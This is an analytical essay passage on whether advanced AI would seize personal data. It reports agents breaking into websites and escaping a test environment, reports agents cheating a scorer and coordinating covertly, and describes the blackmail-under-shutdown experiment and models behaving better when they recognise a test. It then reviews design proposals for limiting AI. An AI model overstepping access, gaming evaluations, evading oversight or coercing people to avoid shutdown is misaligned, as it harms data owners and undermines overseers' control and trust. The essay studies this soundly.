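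Musk also applied this idea to the theory that our world is a computer simulation. He argued that if it is, whoever runs the simulations will cut off the dull ones, so "the most important thing is just don't be boring" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). But wars and plagues aren't boring either, so an observer who wants an interesting world doesn't necessarily want a pleasant one.

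Scott Alexander made this objection to the original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare the two halves. It might also lose interest in happy people once it understood them. The nurse and the burning ward illustrate the same problem. An information-seeking agent values the result of an experiment and cares about the subject's welfare only if that affects what it can learn.

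Musk's argument also compares people with the wrong alternative. We may well be more interesting than a bare planet like Mars, but a superintelligence could put Earth's matter to other uses. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the principles and simulate the rest, or dismantle the planet to build a particle accelerator. For the argument to work, Musk would have to show that the AI would learn more by keeping us alive than by using the same resources in any other way.

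The best argument on Musk's side is that killing everyone would permanently destroy information. An AI that can't foresee what it will want to know later has a reason to keep a source it couldn't replace, as botanists keep rare seeds. But it might preserve what it needed by keeping only a small population, or by scanning people and storing the scans. Collecting more complete data about us would therefore weaken Musk's argument, because the AI would have less left to learn by keeping us alive.

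Even his preferred outcome involves a great deal of surveillance. An AI that spared people because they were interesting would want to observe them, since keeping its distance would mean giving up much of the information that was supposed to justify sparing them. The comparison with chimpanzees isn't very comforting either. People protect some chimpanzees in reserves, but they have also destroyed much of the animals' habitat, and for decades American laboratories infected captive chimpanzees with human diseases because researchers wanted to learn from them.

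Making a machine curious in the sense Musk intends is also difficult. Alexander points out that training rewards behaviour, and many goals could produce the same curious-looking behaviour. An AI rewarded for exploring jungles and distant moons may have learned to want certainty about every object in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be unsure about. If it instead cared only about understanding things that already existed, it might stop people from having children. If it judged how interesting things were by their complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, as the entropy-seeking agent prefers the television.

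*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post on Musk's plan, concludes that making an AI maximally curious is essentially as hard as giving it human values, and wouldn't protect people even if it worked. The claim about difficulty may be too strong, because researchers can already write down an exact formula for information gain, and nobody can write one for human values. But a formula isn't enough if training can't reliably produce an agent that follows it, and an agent that did follow this one would be dangerous.

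Mistakes would also be hard to correct. In February 2026, Musk said on a podcast that he didn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, though they could try to give it the right values. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Musk with admitting this but calls his ideas about setting an AI's goals "confused at best". Alexander had earlier proposed building an AI that follows orders instead. Its owner could tell it to be curious and, if it started cutting people open, tell it to stop. That would give the owner a great deal of power, which is part of what Musk wanted to avoid.

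Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. In an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December 2026, he argued that people could act as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. In Huxiu's translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he also praises a suggestion he heard at a conference, that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. That goal would protect people from steering much better, since cutting a menu from eight dishes to one reduces their freedom. But it is a goal about people's welfare, and the appeal to curiosity was meant to make such a goal unnecessary.

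### The fifth goal

The behavior of the city's system would depend on what its engineers had built. If they had trained a model on old records and it had acquired no goals of its own, it would forecast from whatever data they gave it and wouldn't look for more. If its only goal were to predict its next observation correctly, it would probably cut off all other input and watch a blank screen, because that is easy to predict. Neither outcome fits the goal we gave the system, which is to predict what the residents really do.

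A system with that goal would start by gathering a very large amount of data. Copying existing archives would take little effort, and almost any personal record might improve some forecast. It would have to forecast each resident separately, so ward totals and random samples wouldn't be enough. Cameras and microphones would be more useful to it than to the paperclip maker, because a recent observation can improve hundreds of small forecasts about the same person. The residents' objections would matter to it only as more behaviour to predict or as possible resistance.

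This goal makes far more facts relevant than any of the other four does, but those facts aren't all equally useful, so the AI would still have reasons to leave some data alone. For example, a record of what someone ate in 1987 might not improve tomorrow's forecast enough to be worth reading.

Steering people would then change which data the system needed. Suppose each resident's day initially holds 20 bits of uncertainty. The archives might remove 8 bits and cameras another 4, while the last 8 depend on chance. If the system could put everyone on a strict timetable that reduced the total to 1 bit, the old archives would lose most of their value, because they would describe lives that people no longer led. The system would need fewer facts about each resident, but would have to keep checking that everyone was following the timetable. Newcomers and babies would be harder to predict, since it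 would know little about them.

The system would be more likely to steer people if they were easier to control than to understand. Early on, while residents could still switch it off, imposing a timetable might provoke them to do so, but it could copy their files without being noticed. It would therefore have a reason to study people first and restrict them later. A small preference for leaving people's choices alone might prevent the gentler kinds of steering, unless large gains in accuracy outweighed it.

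An information-seeking version of the system would soon have nothing to learn from a city where everyone ate soup at noon. It might add dishes to the menu, spread false rumours or break up marriages to see what people did next. Its engineers could have described both systems as trying to understand the residents, even though the first would make their lives monotonous and the second would keep disrupting them.

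## Do today's AI systems take data beyond what their tasks need?

Companies often ask AI agents to look things up, though nobody has asked one to predict everything a city's residents do. In 2026, some of the agents asked to look things up entered computer systems that they had no permission to use. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI. These cases don't by themselves show that a superintelligence would gather personal data at scale against people's wishes, which is the middle claim, because an agent can break a rule to get the one file it was told to find without seeking data beyond its task.

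### Three tests

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the population of Leeds in 1901, and the reference room is locked. An assistant who climbs in through the window, copies the figure and leaves has behaved badly, but only wanted the figure. If he also photographs the register of borrowers, he wants something else. We can separate a drive for data from persistence at a task with three tests:

1. The excess test: does the agent take data that its task doesn't need?
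2. The stopping test: does it go on collecting once it has the answer?
3. The storage test: does it keep data for uses outside its task?

A system that wanted data for its own sake, or had learned in training to collect it habitually, would tend to fail all three. A system that was merely persistent would pass them, even if it broke many rules. We have to judge excess by what the agent could have known beforehand. For example, opening ten files to find one figure isn't excessive if nothing showed which file contained it.

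### What the agents were looking for

The independent research lab Transluce found that OpenAI agents had tried to get round refusals at three websites that publish data. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website*, the agents were working on ordinary retrieval tasks unrelated to hacking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that other researchers found agents looking for crime figures on an FBI site. The Australian government then confirmed a more serious case at a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

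| Site | What the agents wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's Digital Library, May | Unspecified data from the library | Apparently nothing |
| Data USA, May | Data from a service that displays public US government figures | Apparently nothing |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, June | A statistics file | The file, which was public |
| FBI crime statistics | Public crime figures | Public crime figures |
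| Medicare statistics portal, June | Figures on public medical spending | Public and non-public files |

At the three sites Transluce studied, the agents first requested the data in the normal way and looked for weaknesses only after receiving errors. This behavior fits persistence better than a drive for data. Transluce called the activity minor but warned that its evidence was incomplete. The agents had tried to open an account with a web service that would have let them keep their requests private, so the worst attempts may have left no public trace.

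MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports OpenAI's explanation that research tasks often direct models towards authoritative sources of public information. The number of government websites involved therefore doesn't show that the agents were interested in governments either. Agents that had to answer a question about cancer in Iowa exchanged more than 100 messages about it on public text-sharing sites, although anyone could have looked up the statistic.

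The Medicare case is harder to judge because the agent reached files that weren't public. It may have taken more than it needed, or it may have opened them to check for the spending figures. Nobody has published enough about the files to settle this. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, for reasons the government hasn't explained. Cyprus Mail reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the system repeatedly told it no.

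OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. This is little evidence of restraint because, according to Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, the portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims or medical histories. To test whether an agent would leave patient records alone, researchers would have to put some within its reach and give it a task that didn't require them.

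### Fifty-three images

In another case, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The company had found 53 instances "to date", so the true number may be higher. It called this "not an appropriate use of this data", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026).

The problem was that the agents moved these images, not that they collected them. The agents already had the images because OpenAI was using them to train its models, and didn't take them from anyone's account or phone. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) explains that the images came from people who had not opted out of having their data used in this way.

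We don't know why the agents uploaded the pictures. An agent might upload a picture because an online tool can only read pictures from a web address. That would be careless, but it would pass all three tests. An agent might also upload a picture to find it again later, which would fail the storage test if the later use had nothing to do with its task. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*, which relays a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says that most of the data agents sent to outside services didn't come from users. This suggests the agents weren't singling out personal material.

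OpenAI wouldn't tell Reuters whether the leaked user images showed real people, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). To protect users' identities, the company had removed account details and filtered out names and contact information before training. OpenAI says it therefore can't trace the images back to their owners, which means the owners couldn't be warned.

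### When the answer wasn't enough

The best evidence on the stopping test comes from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. For each task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by cheating. Many continued for days after finding it.

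The agents didn't believe they had finished, so this is a less clear failure of the stopping test than it looks. They had read about the evaluation online and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack primarily to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

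These agents kept searching because they were wrong about the rules. An agent's stopping point therefore depends on what it believes would count as success. Even a task with a definite end can lead to an open-ended search, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips.

The agents also avoided some information. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag, because they thought the scorer would disqualify anyone who had seen it too early. That makes sense for an agent trying to pass the test, whereas a drive for data would give it no reason to turn down a fact about its own task. The risk the agents saw resembles Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard.

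Other behaviour in the same incident is closer to seeking information in general. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission. OpenAI says some of them stopped thinking about what would help with their own tasks and began looking for access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others.

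Those agents took more data than they needed, at least for the tasks people had given them. This incident comes closer than any other to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the agents had joined a project to fool the scorer, which might have helped all of them, and the data they collected was mainly useful for that project. They sought information about servers, passwords and a scoring program, and showed no comparable interest in the private lives of the people who ran Hugging Face.

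Agents also kept information for later. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as a form of memory and other agents found it. In an earlier episode, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

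That agent was trying to preserve information that the wiki's owner wanted to remove, so it did badly on the storage test. Still, notes are useful for almost any long task, particularly if the agent might otherwise lose what it has learned. The agents were using the wiki to share messages, and a backup of those messages is much smaller than an archive of people's lives. The storage test has a weakness in that it flags both. To tell them apart, we have to look at what an agent keeps and whether it has a use for it.

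### Private emails as leverage

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the agents would have manipulated the company's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. They would have needed personal data to do it. Nobody knows whether they would have, but earlier experiments had given models private facts about a person and a reason to use them.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed the email of a fictional firm and had a goal set by its instructions. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could send emails, and nobody told it to use the affair.

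Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. Explicitly instructing the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

These models found the affair in the firm's email, which it was their job to read, so they didn't collect too much data. But they used a private fact for a purpose that neither the firm nor the executive would have accepted. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a system might do with personal data it already has, and only indirectly about whether it would look for more. Even so, a longer-running system that was willing to blackmail people could start searching for compromising facts in advance.

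Critics objected that the scenario was contrived because the model had one afternoon to act, almost no other way to prevent the shutdown, and a secret that was obviously useful as leverage. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged most of this, saying that putting the important facts so close together may have made blackmail unusually likely, and that they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into what they saw.

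The objection about anecdotes doesn't fit this experiment well, because the experiment had repeated runs and a comparison without the threat. The objection about the lack of alternatives is stronger, and a later study supports it. *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) repeated the scenario with ten models and more than 66,000 runs. Without safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive in about 39% of runs. When they could instead take their concerns to an independent reviewer with the power to pause the shutdown, the rate fell to about 1%. For most of the models, then, using the secret was a last resort.

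Another difficulty is that models can recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this scenario. Training may have made them better behaved, but the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at noticing tests, so a low score today is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would have been before the experiment became known.

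### What the benchmarks measure

In *AgentDAM* (2025), Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues also tested whether web agents doing more ordinary office work use private information only where the task requires it, a principle called data minimisation. They gave agents 246 tasks on realistic copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Each task came with background material that included private details the agent didn't need. For example, an agent might have to report a software fault using a chat in which a colleague also mentions her illness. The agents were prone to including such details in what they wrote.

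Memory makes the problem worse. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had stored more than 100 facts about each invented user. A fact could be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, a diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of these facts after one task but 9.6% after 40, because it revealed different facts on different occasions.

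Neither benchmark measures over-collection. The researchers gave the models the private data, then checked what they disclosed. A model that repeats a colleague's illness in a fault report is failing to leave out information that doesn't belong there, not seeking more. This is a reason not to give agents access to more than they need, but it doesn't show whether they would try to get more by themselves.

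People can also disagree about what a task requires. In September, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and sent the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought the agent would still ask him before accepting an offer, according to Mint. The buyer needed an address to collect the keyboard, so the agent didn't share more data than the task required, but it went further than Robb expected.

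*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of situations in which a model might pursue an intermediate, or instrumental, goal that nobody had asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The paper reports that models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, pursued such goals more often than models trained mainly on people's judgements of their answers. This fits the worry that training for success encourages instrumental goals. But a model copying itself isn't collecting data, and a model may behave differently with real tools than in a short written scenario.

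### Why do agents do it?

One explanation is that the agents reason about means and ends. They were told to find something, ordinary requests failed, and they worked out another way. This explains why the agents at the data sites tried ordinary requests first, and why the agents in July avoided a fact they expected to count against them. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some agents explicitly mentioned the goal in theirs. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the solution it was after.

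That remark is also relevant to Thorstad's argument that capable systems would have decent values. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope. The agents knew what people would object to, but didn't give those objections enough weight to stop.

Another possibility is that training rewarded agents for answers regardless of how they got them. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which the company says may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. Transluce, working from outside the company, suspects something similar. It found simple lookups in November 2025, attempts to work around access limits by March, and probing for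 weaknesses by May and June. It can't prove that training was the cause, and it is less sure that the agents in November were the same ones.

Impossible tasks would make such training more dangerous. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that has learned never to give up will try worse and worse ideas when no good one exists. If the agents had earned some credit for answering "I couldn't find it", they might have stopped much earlier.

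The remaining explanation is that the models are imitating human writing, which includes plenty of hackers, spies and blackmailers. The agents' excited messages about breakthroughs and swarms read like parts of a thriller, and the executive with a secret affair could have come from one. Imitation may explain which ideas occur to a model. It doesn't explain as well why probing became more common during a training run that rewarded success, because imitating a fictional character doesn't in itself increase an agent's reward. It also doesn't fit Claude Opus 4's results well, since a model that was playing a part should have been at least as willing to blackmail someone it believed to be fictional.

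These explanations can all be partly true. A model may learn its range of behaviors from human writing, and training may then strengthen whatever produces answers, including the ability to reason about how to get them. To help separate reasoning from habit, researchers could give an agent the correct answer at the start, convince it that the answer will be accepted, and see whether it still looks for hidden files. If it does, the searching has become a habit that no longer depends on the goal.

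None of the three explanations requires the agents to desire data for its own sake. The incidents give little reason to think they did, since the agents were mostly looking for answers.

### From today's agents to a superintelligence

A well-documented case in 2026 showed that an AI system may take data without permission while trying to look up a medical spending figure. A system doesn't need to be superintelligent, or to be seeking anything from the people concerned, to do this. A harmless task therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI system will respect a refusal.

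It is much harder to say how common such behaviour is. METR had counted 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The July experiments give a rough idea for one setting. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board, so no more than about 6% took part. Many of the others may never have found the board, so we can't conclude they would have declined to join.

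The fact that the agents didn't seek out personal information is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the known tasks called for public statistics or software secrets, and personal information wouldn't have helped with either. An agent that stops working when its task ends also has few later decisions that more information could improve, whereas a superintelligence that worked for decades and dealt with thousands of people would have many. If today's agents don't hoard personal files, it may be because they have no use for them, and more capable systems might have a use for them.

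Greater ability could make overstepping less likely or more likely. Agents overstepped when they were stuck, and a superintelligence would find the Iowa cancer figures easily. But people would give it harder problems, some of them impossible, and OpenAI reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable.

The three tests also work only because these tasks could be finished. An agent looking for one number can collect too much data or search for too long. A system with an open-ended goal, such as our paperclip maker, has no final answer to reach, and hardly any file is certain to be irrelevant to it. It could pass all three tests and still collect data indefinitely. The persistence that agents showed in 2026 would be enough to cause this, even without a drive for data.

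## What makes a system limited by design different?

A system is limited by design if its goals, its permissions or the dispositions it acquired in training keep its use of data within set bounds. Two such systems could both leave a city's medical records alone, one because it has no use for them and the other only because it lacks the password. OpenAI's agents had no permission to leave their test environment in July 2026, but some left it anyway to try to pass the test.

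### Why the difference grows with ability

A superintelligent AI might get around restrictions on its access to data, but it wouldn't try to if it didn't want the data. Similarly, a ten-year-old can open a child lock that keeps a two-year-old away from the biscuits, but a ten-year-old who dislikes biscuits will leave them alone even without a lock.

Suppose an archive is worth v to a system, and an attempt to break in uses resources worth c and succeeds with probability p. If failure has no other drawback, the system gains on average by trying whenever p × v > c. If v = 100, c = 1 and p = 0.001, the attempt isn't worthwhile for a weak system, so a lock is enough to deter it. A superintelligence might raise p to 0.5 and cut c to 0.01, which would make the attempt clearly worthwhile. But if the archive is worth nothing to a system, p × v is zero, and the system has no reason to break in, however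 capable it is.

A lack of interest in private data limits a very capable system only if the data has zero or negative value to it. If the archive is worth only 0.1, the weak system will ignore it, but the superintelligence still gains by breaking in, because 0.5 × 0.1 is more than 0.01. Private data has zero value to a hospital forecaster whose ward totals already contain everything relevant, and negative value to a system if taking it conflicts with something the system values more.

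Permissions, monitoring and isolation are still useful because they make break-ins harder and protect people if the designers were wrong about the system's goals. However, they depend on people fixing weaknesses before the system can exploit them, which is least likely when the system is superintelligent.

### Tasks that end

The simplest way to limit a goal is to give it an end, such as publishing one forecast by 1 October. But the system may still collect a great deal of data before the deadline.

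Asking only for a result that is good enough doesn't solve this. Suppose the health ministry wants a forecast with an expected error below 3%. Using ward totals would give an error of 2.5%, and copying every medical record would reduce it to 2.2%. Both plans meet the target, so the target gives the system no reason to prefer the one that uses less data. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, mentions the worse possibility that an agent designed to seek a good enough result might build another agent that seeks the best possible one, since that is a very effective way to reach the target.

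Designers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, which never adjusts a model in response to outcomes that occur after a limited time. Such training wouldn't reward a system for storing files that became useful only years later, so it shouldn't teach the system to hoard them. It could still teach the system to read any file that helped immediately.

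### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to penalise a system for changing more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a list of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each action, it compares how well it could achieve those goals after taking the action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. Its reward for action a becomes

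R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing),

where R(a) is the reward from the task, Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then achieve auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because a method that counted only losses wouldn't penalize an agent for hiding in a factory to avoid being switched off, which would let it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Including gains also makes the method relevant to data, because copying the city's medical records would make a system better at blackmail, selling insurance and many other things it hasn't been told to do.

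Suppose the system has five auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing, for a total of 50. Copying the records would raise three of these scores by 2, so the change is 6/50, or 0.12. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the penalty is about 0.08. If the records would improve the forecast by only 0.05 on the same scale, the system should not copy them.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without causing side effects, such as bumping into a person or getting a crate stuck in a corner. Nobody told the agent which side effects to avoid, and the method needed only five auxiliary goals, chosen at random. But the version that learned by trial and error failed a test of whether it would let people switch it off. Because it could still disable the off switch one step later, disabling the switch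 immediately seemed to change its abilities very little.

This weakness matters for personal data. If a system can already open an archive, copying the files today rather than tomorrow barely changes what it could achieve. The researchers propose comparing the results several steps ahead. That works for an off switch, because the chance to disable it soon passes, but it may not work for an archive that stays open for years. The penalty would discourage a system from breaking into an archive much more than from reading one it can already open.

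A superintelligence might also already be so capable that more data would add little to its measured abilities. Raising the weight λ would make it more cautious, but in the experiments the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. For a superintelligence, the difficulty would be finding a measure of violations it couldn't fool.

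### Choosing from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard a system searches for the best action. Her *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as everything that hospital clerks do when they prepare a forecast. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the resulting limit on any action a:

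P(quantilizer does a) ≤ P(clerk does a) / q.

If clerks steal an archive once in a million cases and q is 1%, the quantilizer steals it at most once in ten thousand. Even if every theft is among the best 1% of the clerks' actions, thefts are only a hundred times as common there as among all their actions. A system that always chose the highest-scoring action would steal the archive every time if theft scored best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

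One in ten thousand is a low risk for a single decision, but a system that made a million such decisions a day could steal archives up to 100 times a day. Designers would also have to apply the limit to whole plans. Clerks open individual patients' files all the time, so a system that quantilized each step separately could open a million files, though no clerk would do that.

The limit also depends on how the clerks behave. If they look up their neighbours in 2% of cases, then under the formula a system with q set to 1% could do so every time. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where designers could get a distribution they trust. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. A language model could be used this way, but it has learned from stories about spies and blackmailers as well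 as from the work of honest clerks.

Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Each system received a score that didn't fully match what its designer wanted. The robot's score, for instance, rewarded leaning forward, so a system that maximised it learned to fall over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. But a system that simply imitated human players did somewhat better than the quantilizers in the car and pinball tasks, and in the robot task only the quantilizer with the strictest selection clearly beat imitation.

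A quantilizer's safety guarantee weakens as the quantilizer becomes more ambitious. To find plans that only one clerk in a billion would think of, designers would need to set q at about a billionth, and the formula would then allow the one-in-a-million theft every time. So a quantilizer could be a very good clerk, but it couldn't safely use most of a superintelligence's abilities. Google DeepMind similarly says in its document that limiting how strongly a system optimises would greatly reduce its performance, and doesn't expect the method to be worth that loss.

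### Removing the reason to influence people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing what a system gets credit for without limiting its ability to optimise. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn it 10, but the agent would have to push a person out of the way and into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10 points.

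The researchers calculate the agent's reward as if the person would stay where he was whatever the agent did. The agent then gains nothing by pushing him, so it takes the long path and earns 1 point. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. In a causal influence diagram, the method removes the causal paths from the agent's decision to its reward that run through the person's position.

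Farquhar and colleagues intend this method for what they call *delicate* states, such as someone's political beliefs. It is hard for designers to specify what those beliefs should be, and an agent that deliberately changed them could easily do harm. The method could also help with the city's fifth system, which might steer residents to make them predictable. Its designers would score each lunch forecast against what the resident would have eaten if the system had left her alone, so the system would gain nothing by buying the café and cutting the menu.

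But the designers would need to know what she would have eaten. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't determine such quantities without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step. A simulation can supply them, but the best simulation of the city's residents would probably be the superintelligence's own, and people might not be able to check it.

Removing a system's incentive to cause an effect doesn't prevent it from causing that effect by accident. In a simulated service that recommended articles, removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

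The published method limits a system's reasons for changing people, but a system with no reason to change a woman's opinions may still benefit from knowing them. Designers could perhaps extend the method to data by calculating rewards as if the system's knowledge of private records never changed. The system would then get no reward for copying a file. By analogy with the ice cream, it wouldn't break into the archive, but it would use a file that someone had left accessible to it.

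### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a highly capable AI system that has no goals. This "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on building superintelligence safely.

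Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that it began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

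The design has two main parts. First, the training data would separate facts from claims. If the mayor writes that crime has fallen, the data would record that the mayor wrote this, and the model would have to estimate whether it was true. It would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them, which should make it less likely to acquire their drives. Second, training would use a fixed set of data and never reward the model for what happened after people received its answers. The model could predict the consequences of an answer, but training wouldn't favour answers for their consequences.

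In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right at random, and published forecasts influence the odds. If training treats left and right symmetrically, the predictor can't learn to push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. It could still learn to push the number towards zero. The protection also depends on the possible outcomes being symmetrical, which is much harder to establish for what people eat or how they vote.

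The paper's central result is that, under its assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by the size of their errors and define R as the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are theoretical, and my figures only illustrate the formula.

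An honest predictor that works as designed may still cause harm with a single correct answer, such as by revealing a woman's illness to her employer. The design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much, and designers could count exposure of private facts as one of those harms. But the safety argument excludes deliberate misuse by people. Even if the predictor has no desire for data, a government could give it every archive in a city and ask who was likely to join a protest.

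The predictor may also be part of a larger system in which separate code carries out searches and other actions. If that code repeatedly queried the predictor about which file would most improve a forecast and then fetched that file, the combined system would gather data much as an agent does. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

Critics doubt that the predictor itself would stay free of goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that it would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training might accidentally produce a hidden optimiser, but argue that it would have to mislead the guardrail consistently, which would either increase its training error or show up in the explanations it gives for its answers.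 They concede that it might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which those explanations wouldn't reveal.

The practical objection is harder to answer at present. The 2026 paper specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In November 2026, CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* still described LawZero as striving to develop safe AI. Bengio acknowledged to interviewer Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and said that in the short term a predictor could help monitor existing ones better. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

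If the design works, this limit should become stronger as the system becomes more capable, unlike an external lock, which becomes less reliable. The 2025 paper argues that training has a single best solution, so more computing power brings the model closer to it. But the 2026 paper adds that this solution is only as good as the data and starting assumptions used, and may miss some hazards.

### Rules about where information may go

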